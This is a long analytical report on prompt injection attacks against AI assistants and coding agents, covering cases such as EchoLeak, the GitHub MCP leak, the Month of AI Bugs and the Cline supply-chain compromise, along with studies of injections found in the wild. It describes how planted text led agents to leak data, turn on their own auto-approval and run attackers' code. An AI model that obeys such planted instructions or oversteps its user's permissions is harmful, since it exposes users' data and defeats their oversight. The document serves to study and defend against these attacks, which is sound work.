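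*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. That is too strong, since only the people who reported the attack are known to have used it, and the attacks on Bard and Slack AI had also worked on products in public use. Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of an attack already found in "a dozen different products". Ravia, whose company sells protection against such attacks, argues more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or document, or could reach only limited data. EchoLeak had neither limitation, which is a real difference even if its footnote-style link was one more formatting loophole.

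The repair also followed the usual pattern. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming external content and added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations. The second change does more than close a channel, because it keeps some untrusted text from reaching the model. It also makes Copilot less useful, since much office work involves messages from outside.

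### What workplace access added

In the 2023 plugin attack, the victim had to install two plugins and ask ChatGPT to open the attacker's page, and lost a 20-word summary of one email. With EchoLeak, the attacker needed only an email address. A company can't block email from strangers without giving up much of the inbox's purpose. Microsoft had limited Copilot to employees, reasonably assuming that only they could then instruct it. Once Copilot read their inboxes, anyone who could email them could try to instruct it too.

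Attackers could also reach more data than before. Copilot can open whatever the employee can open, which might include the payroll for someone in finance or the details of a pending merger for a lawyer. EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the documents retrieved for the question. An attacker could also write to many employees at once and wait for one to ask a useful question. Reddy and Gujral put the number of businesses using Copilot by mid-2024 at more than 10,000. Ravia believes that no setting available to their administrators would have prevented the attack.

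In June 2025, researchers reported an attack called ShadowLeak to OpenAI. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and compiles reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Visually hidden text in an email instructed the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent runs on OpenAI's computers, so the request never passed through the victim's browser or their organization's network, and an organization monitoring its own traffic might not detect the theft. The attack also didn't need to display an image, so restricting images would not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no evidence that criminals had used it.

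### The leaks of 2026

Microsoft's assistants still had flaws that exposed users' data in 2026. In May, Willison described one in Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to its own user's inbox without approval. The messages stayed in the user's account, but they could contain external images, and opening a message could send the attacker a link for downloading the user's files. In June, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that could take emails, calendar entries and files through Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature after one click on a genuine Microsoft link, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

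Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok, that stole users' chats and other personal information. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, hid the instructions in a web page in a form that safety filters didn't recognize. xAI had known about the attack since June, but it still worked when Ars Technica published on 20 August. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an earlier leak of users' messages and internet addresses. xAI said that leak had no practical impact and closed the ticket.

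The other August report described how researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal a password from a user's inbox. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the two attacks as similar. That same week, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, a set of Copilot flaws that Varonis had reported in December 2025. Microsoft took about eight months to fix them, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

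On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each begins with an email that the victim never opens, and Copilot again retrieves it while answering an ordinary request. The attacks were Cato's own research, and Cato knows of no affected customers, although *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to hackers and a "campaign".

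The three attacks send data out in different ways. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. It adds that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, did not block outgoing traffic as its documentation said it would. Microsoft patched the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying, eighteen months after EchoLeak, that "too little progress has been made".

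## What can a hijacked agent do that a hijacked chatbot cannot?

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot let strangers steal information that an employee could read. An agent can usually change things too, and it doesn't wait for the user between steps, so planted text can set off a long series of operations before anyone checks.

Coding agents tend to have the widest access. An agent asked to fix a reported bug will read the report, search the code, edit several files, run the tests and submit the result. For this it needs write access to the files and a command line, the text interface from which a program can start almost any other program on the computer. The commands it runs can often also read credentials stored on the machine, such as the tokens that log the programmer in to a cloud service without a password. Colleagues then install software that the agent helped to build, and automated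 jobs reuse files that it left behind. NVIDIA presented attacks against such tools in August 2025, and its blog post about them links greater autonomy to wider access and less predictable behavior.

### Private notes in a public pull request

Programmers store and share code on GitHub, a website that keeps each project in a public or private repository. Anyone with an account can post an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub publishes a connector, a package of tools that lets a model read issues, open files and propose changes. The connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that one connector could work with many AI applications.

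Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the Zurich security company tested that May. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones containing personal projects. They then posted an issue on the game with a friendly suggestion that the project say more about its author. When the account's owner asked Claude to look at the game's open issues, the agent read the suggestion, opened the private repositories to learn about the author, and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The game's repository was public, so anyone could read the pull request. It named a private project and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

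The agent used only the owner's access, which covered every repository in the account. It sent the data out in a pull request, which coding agents normally produce, so it needed no hidden image or suspicious link. The rules that vendors had adopted after the chatbot leaks, such as refusing to load outside images, would not have stopped this.

Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs argues that this offers less protection than it appears to because many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though it gives no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action carefully. That would have worked here, because the calls to open private repositories were visible and had little to do with the game's bugs. But users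 would have to read every request in a task they had handed over to save time.

The researchers found no bug in GitHub's connector and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem on its own servers. That August, GitHub (2025) partly addressed it by starting to scan for passwords and access tokens in connector calls that involve public repositories. The scan closes an important route, because a leaked token can let an attacker into other systems. It would presumably have missed the salary and the planned move, which look like ordinary text.

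Invariant Labs proposed a stricter rule that lets an agent access only one repository per session. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules. Under this one, an agent that had read the game's issues could not have opened the private projects, regardless of what the model did. The rule would also block legitimate jobs that span two repositories, such as updating a shared library and the program that uses it.

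### A support ticket with an administrator's access

Supabase hosts databases for app developers. Its customers often rely on row-level security, a set of database rules that limit which rows each user can see, so that one shopper can't read another's orders. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis published a way for a shopper to get around those rules through a developer's AI assistant.

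The attacker submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent. Later, a developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's connector, which in this set-up logs in as service_role, an administrator's role that the row-level rules don't apply to. The agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions to fetch private data from elsewhere in the database, and writes that data into the ticket's text, where the attacker can read it.

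The agent was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. The developer's rules were correct and protected the app's ordinary users from one another, but they did not stop a ticket that reached the database through the administrator's account.

Willison (2025) pointed out that a single connector supplied everything the attacker needed, because it could read private data, read text written by strangers, and write to a place the attacker could see. Read-only access would have stopped this attack because the agent could not have put the data into the ticket, but an agent with another way to send data out would still be at risk.

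A Supabase engineer replied on the programming forum Hacker News that the company planned to let customers choose which services a model could reach and whether it could write to them, add warnings to its documentation, and try detecting injections with another model. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had ignored Supabase's disclosure process and messages. One commenter doubted that detection could ever work and compared it to cleaning up a stranger's program before running it with full trust. The planned permissions look more useful than detection because they limit what the agent can do even when detection fails.

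Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) acknowledges that the attack works with the connector's default settings. General Analysis had demonstrated the attack on a test database, which showed that customers were exposed but involved no theft of their data.

### Browsers that are already logged in

An agent that operates a web browser can act through its user's logins. The user has usually logged in to a mail account, a bank and several shops, and those sites treat the browser's requests as the user's until the login expires. Browsers have long had rules that stop code on one site from reading pages on another. An agent defeats the purpose of those rules because it can read a page on one site and then click on another, as its user would.

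Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant of this kind. In 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested Comet and found that it followed instructions in web content. One test used a feature that lets users give the assistant a screenshot of a page. The researchers put text into an image in colors so close to the background that a person could not see it. According to Willison, the model read the text and treated it as instructions. A user who takes a screenshot could reasonably think they had chosen exactly what the assistant would see.

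Brave warned that someone logged in to sensitive accounts could lose money or private data after just asking for a summary of a Reddit post. Brave described this as a possibility, and it has a commercial interest in raising doubts about a rival. But it also argued that the weakness affects all AI-powered browsers, which would presumably include any that Brave builds. That argument is hard to dismiss because ordinary browsing consists largely of reading pages written by strangers.

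### Eight ways to run an attacker's code

If an agent can use a computer's command line, an attacker who hijacks it can often try to take over the machine instead of searching for a particular secret. Security specialists call this remote code execution. The attacker's commands run with the agent's permissions and can install a program that keeps working after the chat ends.

In August 2025, Rehberger ran a project called the Month of AI Bugs on this kind of problem. Almost every day, he published a report on a vulnerability in an AI product, usually a coding agent. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering 15 named products. In eight of the posts, planted text let the attacker run code or control the agent remotely. This result appears in five of the titles, and the other three posts cover Codex, Devin and Jules.

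| Product | What the hijacked agent did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Codex | Connected to an attacker's server on a domain that its list of approved destinations allowed |
| Amp | Edited its settings to permit new commands and connectors |
| Devin | Downloaded malware and started it |
| OpenHands | Downloaded and ran a program that a web page presented as a support tool |
| GitHub Copilot | Switched on a setting that approved all its later commands |
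| Google Jules | Took orders from an attacker over an unrestricted internet connection |
| Amazon Q Developer | Used a file-search command that can also start other programs |
| AWS Kiro | Changed its own configuration |

The Copilot attack shows how an agent's permission to edit files can become permission to run commands. Copilot's agent normally asked before running a command, but it could create and edit project files without asking, evidently because its developers considered file changes easy to inspect and undo. One of those files held the editor's settings, including an option to approve every action automatically. The planted text got the agent to turn that option on, and the agent could then run commands without confirmation. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a December 2025 talk, Rehberger showed that agents could also edit one another's settings when a programmer used two of them on the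 same project.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running most commands, but its list of safe commands exempted a few that seemed only to check network connections. These commands look up a website's name, and the request travels to a server run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a name can therefore receive data that the agent includes in the name it looks up. The developers had blocked only the more obvious tools for sending data.

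*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the first 15 reports and highlights a sequence that Rehberger calls the "AI Kill Chain". An injection gets into the context, the agent acts as a confused deputy, and the harness runs the resulting tool calls automatically. The last step distinguishes these agents from the chatbots of 2022.

The vendors' responses varied widely. Anthropic fixed the lookup problem 11 days after Rehberger's report, Amazon fixed the file-search flaw in 12 days, and Microsoft repaired Copilot on 12 August. Google had known since February 2024 that its models obeyed instructions written in invisible characters, but had not stopped this in the models themselves by December 2025. Willison found that an alarming number of vendors had fixed nothing in the 90 or 120 days before publication. He thought most were reluctant because a fix would have made the product much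 less useful. That seems right for Devin, which is meant to work alone with a browser and a command line. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how instructions on a website or in a GitHub issue could let an attacker fully compromise Devin's machine.

Rehberger chose his own targets and published the attacks that worked, so his list can't be used to estimate how often coding agents in general fail. The results of a separate six-month investigation are harder to explain by selection. It found more than thirty vulnerabilities, with at least one in every AI coding tool it tested, according to OODA Loop's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an ‘IDEsaster’*.

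Newer products remained open to attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) described how comments on a GitHub issue could make Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run an attacker's commands. The agents relied on information about who had written each comment, which an attacker could forge by imitating the markers that separate pieces of data. The AI Now Institute, a research group, got Claude Code and Codex to run hostile code from a codebase the agents were supposed to check.

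Write access also lets an attack spread. The final post in Rehberger's series presented AgentHopper, an experimental virus for coding agents. When a programmer asks an agent to examine infected code, the injection makes the agent run a program that copies the infection into the programmer's other repositories and uploads them to GitHub. The next person who downloads one of those repositories and opens it with an agent spreads the infection further. The planted text included separate instructions for several products because each needed a different exploit. Rehberger added a manual approval step to keep the virus from escaping the demonstration. Unlike the email worm Morris-II, which needed an assistant to draft a reply, AgentHopper could spread through ordinary shared code.

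### One issue title, thousands of downloads

In early 2026, somebody used a hijacked agent to tamper with Cline, an open-source coding agent that had recently reached five million installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added a bot based on Claude to sort and answer the project's many GitHub issues. Security researcher Adnan Khan wrote in *Clinejection* (2026) that the resulting flaw gave anyone with a GitHub account a way to tamper with Cline's releases.

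The bot, which used Claude, ran whenever someone opened an issue, and the software inserted the issue's title into the bot's prompt. The maintainers had given the bot command-line access, so an attacker could write a title that got it to install a package of their choice. Packages can run a script as soon as they are installed, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, and it worked every time.

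The maintainers had given the bot permission to read Cline's code and write on issues, but not to publish anything. These limits didn't protect the cache, a shared storage area where GitHub's automated jobs leave files for later jobs to reuse. A separate job built a test version of Cline every night and had the credentials to publish it. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the old files, then put altered ones in their place. At about two in the morning, the nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code, which could steal the credentials. The same credentials could also publish the main product, so keeping the test version separate did not contain the damage.

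Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and sent three more messages over the next five weeks without getting a useful reply. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within about 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line version, and left the exposed one active. The maintainers had checked a page listing the organization's tokens, and it showed none in use, according to Cline's post-mortem, reproduced in part in *Postmortem* (skybrian, 2026). On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered that it had replaced everything.

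On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline that worked like the real one but also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. It stayed available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. The number of affected computers is unknown, since one machine can download a package several times and automated build systems also download packages. A report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives Cline's normal traffic as around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The attacker apparently didn't need to attract victims, because the altered version went to people and machines that would have installed Cline anyway.

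Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the break-in to an issue opened on 28 January, before Khan had published anything. Khan's test copy had been public, and the intruder apparently found the technique there. The account that opened the issue imitated GitHub's own automation in its name. Five minutes later, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The same account had tested a different weakness at another company the day before, and Bargury concludes that it probably belonged to someone hunting for bugs to report. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. The planted issue, the suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job over the following days and the later use of the token are circumstantial evidence that the intruder used the route Khan described.

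Cline found no evidence that the altered version had exposed user data. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Bargury objected to Cline's description of the breach as low-severity. Both positions are reasonable, since Plate was judging what the package did and Bargury was judging what the token allowed. Whoever held the token could have shipped a program that stole passwords from every machine that downloaded the package.

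The victims in this case had never used the triage bot and had no way of knowing it existed. They trusted a package because it came from its usual publisher.

### A personal agent with the whole computer

The altered version of Cline installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers to handle everyday tasks. By early 2026, OpenClaw had more than 160,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. It can use the command line, access the whole disk and run in the background after a restart. Likhith notes that it can access any password, key or settings file that its user can open. An OpenClaw installation that also reads its owner's email would be exposed to incoming messages, as Copilot is, and would have the powers of a coding agent.

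OpenClaw also had an ordinary security flaw that did not involve the model. In versions before late January 2026, an attacker could gain full control by leaving one field out of a connection request. An attacker who takes over such an agent by any route can do everything the agent can.

OpenClaw withstood the best public test of planted emails against it. Fernando Irarrázaval put a secret on a test installation and invited people to extract it by sending the agent email. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and none of them got the secret. The attempts cost $500 in model fees and led Google to suspend the email account for receiving too much mail. Willison (2026) found the result surprising, and said it matched his impression of the effort AI companies had been putting in.

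If the 6,000 failed attempts had been independent, they would suggest a success rate below about one in 2,000, but they were not independent, and many participants were probably casual. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against revealing credentials, editing its own files or executing commands based on an email. An owner who wants an assistant to act on email, such as by filing an invoice or changing a booking, would have to loosen some of those rules. The experiment is good evidence that a recent model with strict instructions can resist direct requests for a secret.

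Rehberger had more success with a less direct method later in the year. He attacked Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking the user to approve every step and which Anthropic had recently made the default. The planted text got the agent to unpack an archive and run a program that looked harmless. When the program loaded a standard component of the Python programming language, it also loaded a file from the archive that had the same name as another component and contained the attacker's code. Rehberger put the success rate at 80 percent, according to Willison. This attack required only that the model miss what a routine operation would do, whereas attackers in the OpenClaw contest had to persuade the model to do something it had been told never to do.

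### What connectors changed

Although these products had different makers and purposes, many ended up with the same mixture of access, partly because of connectors. Before MCP, a company that wanted its assistant to use an outside service usually had to build the link itself, which gave it at least one chance to consider the risks. With MCP as a common standard, a user can add GitHub, a database and a messaging service to the same assistant in an afternoon, and the assistant's maker may never learn which ones they chose.

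As with plugins, each company can review only its own part. Neither GitHub nor Anthropic could notice that one user kept private notes in the same account as a public game where strangers could post. Invariant Labs stresses that its attack worked even though every tool was trustworthy. Earlier warnings about MCP had focused on malicious connectors, whose descriptions can contain injections. Users can avoid those by installing only official connectors, but that precaution would not have helped here because GitHub's connector was official.

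Willison warned in 2023 about pairs of plugins, but a single connector can now create the same risk, as he observed of GitHub's. A code host holds private repositories alongside public posts, and a support database holds company records next to messages from anyone who fills in a form. A user who only counts connectors or avoids mixing them will miss this risk.

OpenAI ran the only plugin store and could set its rules, but nobody has that control over every MCP connector, because users can install one from any source and link it to any compatible application. Connectors also often get broad access, such as a login that covers all of someone's repositories or a database role that ignores row-level rules. Such access is quick to set up and rarely causes errors, so people have little reason to narrow it until an attack occurs.

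A hijacked agent may also be able to expand the set of tools it can reach. Amp's agent could rewrite settings that included its connectors, so planted text could make it add one that the user had never chosen. An earlier review of the connectors would then no longer show everything the agent could reach.

Opinions differ on who should fix this. Invariant Labs wants rules in the software that runs the agent, because calls to every service pass through it. Supabase put safeguards into its connector, though a commenter on Hacker News found it odd to treat the connector as the security boundary. Software around the agent is better placed to stop data moving between services, since a connector can reliably limit only its own service. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), Rehberger's paper on the Month of AI Bugs, argues that vendors have been shifting the responsibility to end users, most of whom see only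 a menu of services to switch on.

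## How much of this do real attackers do?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, with the tampering at Cline as the main exception. Evidence about criminals is more limited, and people often confuse its three forms: demonstrations, planted text found in the wild, and confirmed losses.

A demonstration shows that an attack can work against a particular product, usually before the vendor fixes it, but not whether anyone else has tried it. There were many demonstrations in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. In the autumn, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten leading models to lift spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). That should worry anyone who plans to give an agent a bank card,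 but it doesn't show that attackers have stolen money this way.

Planted text is evidence that somebody wanted to influence an AI system, but it rarely shows whether any agent read the text, let alone obeyed it. To confirm a loss, an investigator must identify a victim and some harm, then show that the planted text led the agent to take the action that caused the harm. That link is hard to establish even in public cases such as Cline, where the evidence for it is still circumstantial.

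### Counting injections on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) has the largest count of planted text. Its main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers, including ones that no web page links to.

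The team searched all this for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and got 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google scanned Common Crawl for its own study, also published in April, and most of its early matches were educational too.

To remove these, Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches that shared the same wording, surroundings and position on the page. Two reviewers judged whether the text in each group worked as an instruction to a machine or merely quoted one. They opened representative pages in a browser, went through unresolved matches one by one, and cross-checked a sample of 200 judgments from each reviewer. In total, 15,387 matches passed. About half were in response headers, information that a server sends before the page, and the team accepted all of these as genuine. That seems reasonable, since people rarely put tutorials in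 headers.

The later paper *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives the result as 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion addresses, or about one per 78,000. That rate is too high because some of the injections came from other sources, an easy mistake to make because the original abstract puts the two totals side by side. Of the 15,387 injections, 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, which the original team had queried for the suspicious phrases, and there is no matching count of pages searched. The other 12,075 came from the 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses, or about one per 99,000. Some pages contain several injections, so only about one address in 124,000 has any.

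Even the corrected rate is a minimum. The search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, as well as text that a site shows only to AI visitors. Common Crawl also includes little content that requires a login, such as much of social media. Google left social media for a separate study.

Site operators had written 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections into their own sites. Another 18 percent were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2 percent were in comments and similar posts. The injections had a mix of purposes, counted below across all three sources. The counts add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several purposes.

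| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Don't reuse this profile or train on this text |
| Spotting AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Abandon the current task |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
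| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions or a secret |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which is debatable. The most common wording, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers. A site owner who puts that in a header is probably trying to spoil the output of a program that copies the site, and may well see this as self-defense. Data theft is easier to classify, but there were only 13 attempts, nine of which were requests for just the system's own instructions. Another 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

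The techniques were crude. In 99 percent of cases, the text was simply an instruction to the model to drop its task and do something else, and 43 percent added jailbreak-style language. Just 54 templates produced 95 percent of the injections. About 87 percent were invisible to a human visitor, for example because the text was in a header or a code comment or matched the background color. However, the search looked for stock phrases, so it would mostly find attacks that used them. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like an ordinary office request.

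### Why prevalence is not harm

Planted text does no damage until an agent reads it, the model follows it, and the agent has something worth stealing or an action worth triggering. The web count measures none of these steps. Khodayari and colleagues tested the second by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent.

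Small models did worst, obeying injections 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Closed commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. Some models failed to obey only because they ran out of context when they received a page's full code. Six times, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

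Answering in German does little harm. The models in this test had no tools, and agents may do better or worse, so the result isn't a success rate for attacks on agents.

A low count isn't reassuring either, because one well-placed message may matter more than a hundred thousand pages that ask for random numbers. An attacker who wants one company's files has no reason to put instructions on thousands of public pages. EchoLeak needed a single email, which no web archive would contain, and the Cline intruder apparently needed one issue title.

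Google found a similar mixture on the web. SecurityWeek lists Google's categories as pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search optimization, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. One page contained instructions to email a computer's password file and login keys. But Google saw few advanced attacks and little use of the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale." Google also measured a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, apparently from a low base.

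### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub is a more likely place for serious attacks because many projects there now run agents that read whatever strangers post. Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, a security vendor, and Nakibly also teaches at the Technion. They looked for text that GitHub hides from people but passes on to agents, mostly comments in a page's code. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, plus a partial archive of earlier activity and comments. Of these 142.7 million items, 4.9 million contained hidden text.

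One language model screened those and flagged 34,448, and a stronger model kept 13,141. Nakibly and Babo then removed 7,890 whose hidden text came from a project's own form, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and found 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI.

The models had labeled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of those. The reviewers found another 11 attacks among items with a different label, for a total of 43. A count based on the models' labels would have been almost 24 times too high, so a vendor's count of injections detected by its automated systems could also be inflated.

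In 1,519 of the 2,281 findings, or two thirds, developers were steering their own agents. In one project, before working on an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the issue. Another 374 findings set preferences for someone's AI, such as asking the reviewer to write in Japanese. A further 345 were defensive, and typically told contributors' agents to leave a section for a human to fill in. Few of these findings are prompt injection attacks.

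The rate of hidden text more than doubled over the four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests. The growth came from developers' messages to their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, then 5, 8 and 4 in the following months, too few to show a trend.

The friendly messages do create a risk, because anyone who can comment can post an identical message. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval or a skipped check. They did not test whether the software that reads these markers verifies who wrote them, and they saw no attacker copy a real marker.

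The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets from the agent, 16 to make it do an extra task, and 8 to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request. Some were petty. One account made 11 of them, all issues that asked any agent working on them to star and follow the account's projects. A user of a small Discord game bot requested a new command with a hidden bonus of a million points for themselves.

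Nine of the attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's setup first. In July 2026 somebody filed a plausible bug report on Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained hidden instructions telling the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where a later step might publish it. Almost half the attacks targeted projects run by six large technology companies.

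It isn't clear how many of these people were criminals. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an exploit works, and several targets pay rewards for reported bugs. Nakibly and Babo count them as attacks because those services can receive real secrets. That is fair from the victim's point of view, but it means the 43 probably include some bounty hunters.

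They also replayed the attacks offline against five current models with imitation tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instructions, though they sometimes returned no answer. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with 8 of the 43. Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort new issues, a high-volume job for which a developer would naturally choose a small model. Removing the hidden comments stopped every attack. The replay doesn't show whether any of the 43 worked on the live projects. On 10 November, 34 of them were still readable. The count also leaves out instructions in visible text, so it would have missed the attack on Cline, which put them in an issue's title.

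### Attempts with a clear purpose

By July 2026, the security vendor Zscaler had found websites that tried to make AI agents pay. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python library, filled with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help might find it. Hidden text claimed that the agent needed a $3 license key to fix an error and that it could pay by card or in the cryptocurrency Ether. Paying in Ether produced a fake key.

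Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The company calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the evidence. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real money and, by design, no spending limit. The scammer's wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page asked, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it.

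That caution is missing from an AI-written entry on the case in the public incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), records "financial losses" and classes the harm as realized, but Zscaler's evidence supports neither claim. The OECD says such entries don't represent its official views, but anyone who counts incidents from the database would count this one.

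Zscaler's other case was a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden instructions for models to rank the copy first. Of 26 models, one accepted the copy as genuine when given it alone, and a different one did when given it alongside other websites but not the real DeBank. None did when the real site was included.

Scammers have also aimed injections at AI systems that review ads, rather than at a victim's agent. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text telling any AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 says attackers are "actively" weaponizing indirect injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which this trick got past an ad checker in use.

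Criminals can now buy tools for prompt injection. The security vendor Proofpoint monitors underground forums, and its *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions from about $150 a month for software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant may read it there while summarizing the week. One sample PDF passed a scan by many antivirus products because its only malicious content was a sentence of text.

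An advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought the tool or that it works, and Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the sentence in that PDF. The title of Underhill's August article on the findings, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), goes further than Proofpoint does. According to Proofpoint, criminals have mostly not changed their habits, because tricking people still works well. It also says the "vast majority" of reporting on injection comes from research and speculation.

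The strangest case involves Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026, a developer reported that the company's official command-line tool had begun returning errors with instructions for the AI agent running it. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the instructions told the agent to provide the computer's login name, the user's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, which suggested the instructions came from the service itself rather than a tampered copy of the tool.

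Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, which it described as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of calls. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. The developer had also received the text after a single call, which the company has not explained. Nobody has shown that any agent handed over the data. Still, the user had chosen this supplier and logged in to it, so a rule that distrusts only strangers' text would have let the instructions through.

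### Have attackers stolen real money?

In September 2025, Willison (2025) shared a magazine article that quoted him as saying "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". He feared that people wouldn't take the risk seriously until such a theft happened. A brief news search found no confirmed theft on that scale between then and early December 2026, but it may have missed one.

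Some losses could easily go undetected or unreported. The records may show only an employee opening files and sending a message. A company that later discovers a leak may blame a stolen password, or it may trace the leak to an assistant and choose not to publish that. The intrusion at Cline came to light partly because the altered package was public.

Hidden thefts probably aren't the whole explanation, though. If criminals were already making much money from injections, the web and GitHub studies should have found more attempted thefts than they did, even allowing for what they missed. Proofpoint has a better explanation, which is that criminals have little reason to switch to injections while ordinary phishing is profitable. It expects that to change as companies deploy more agents worth attacking.

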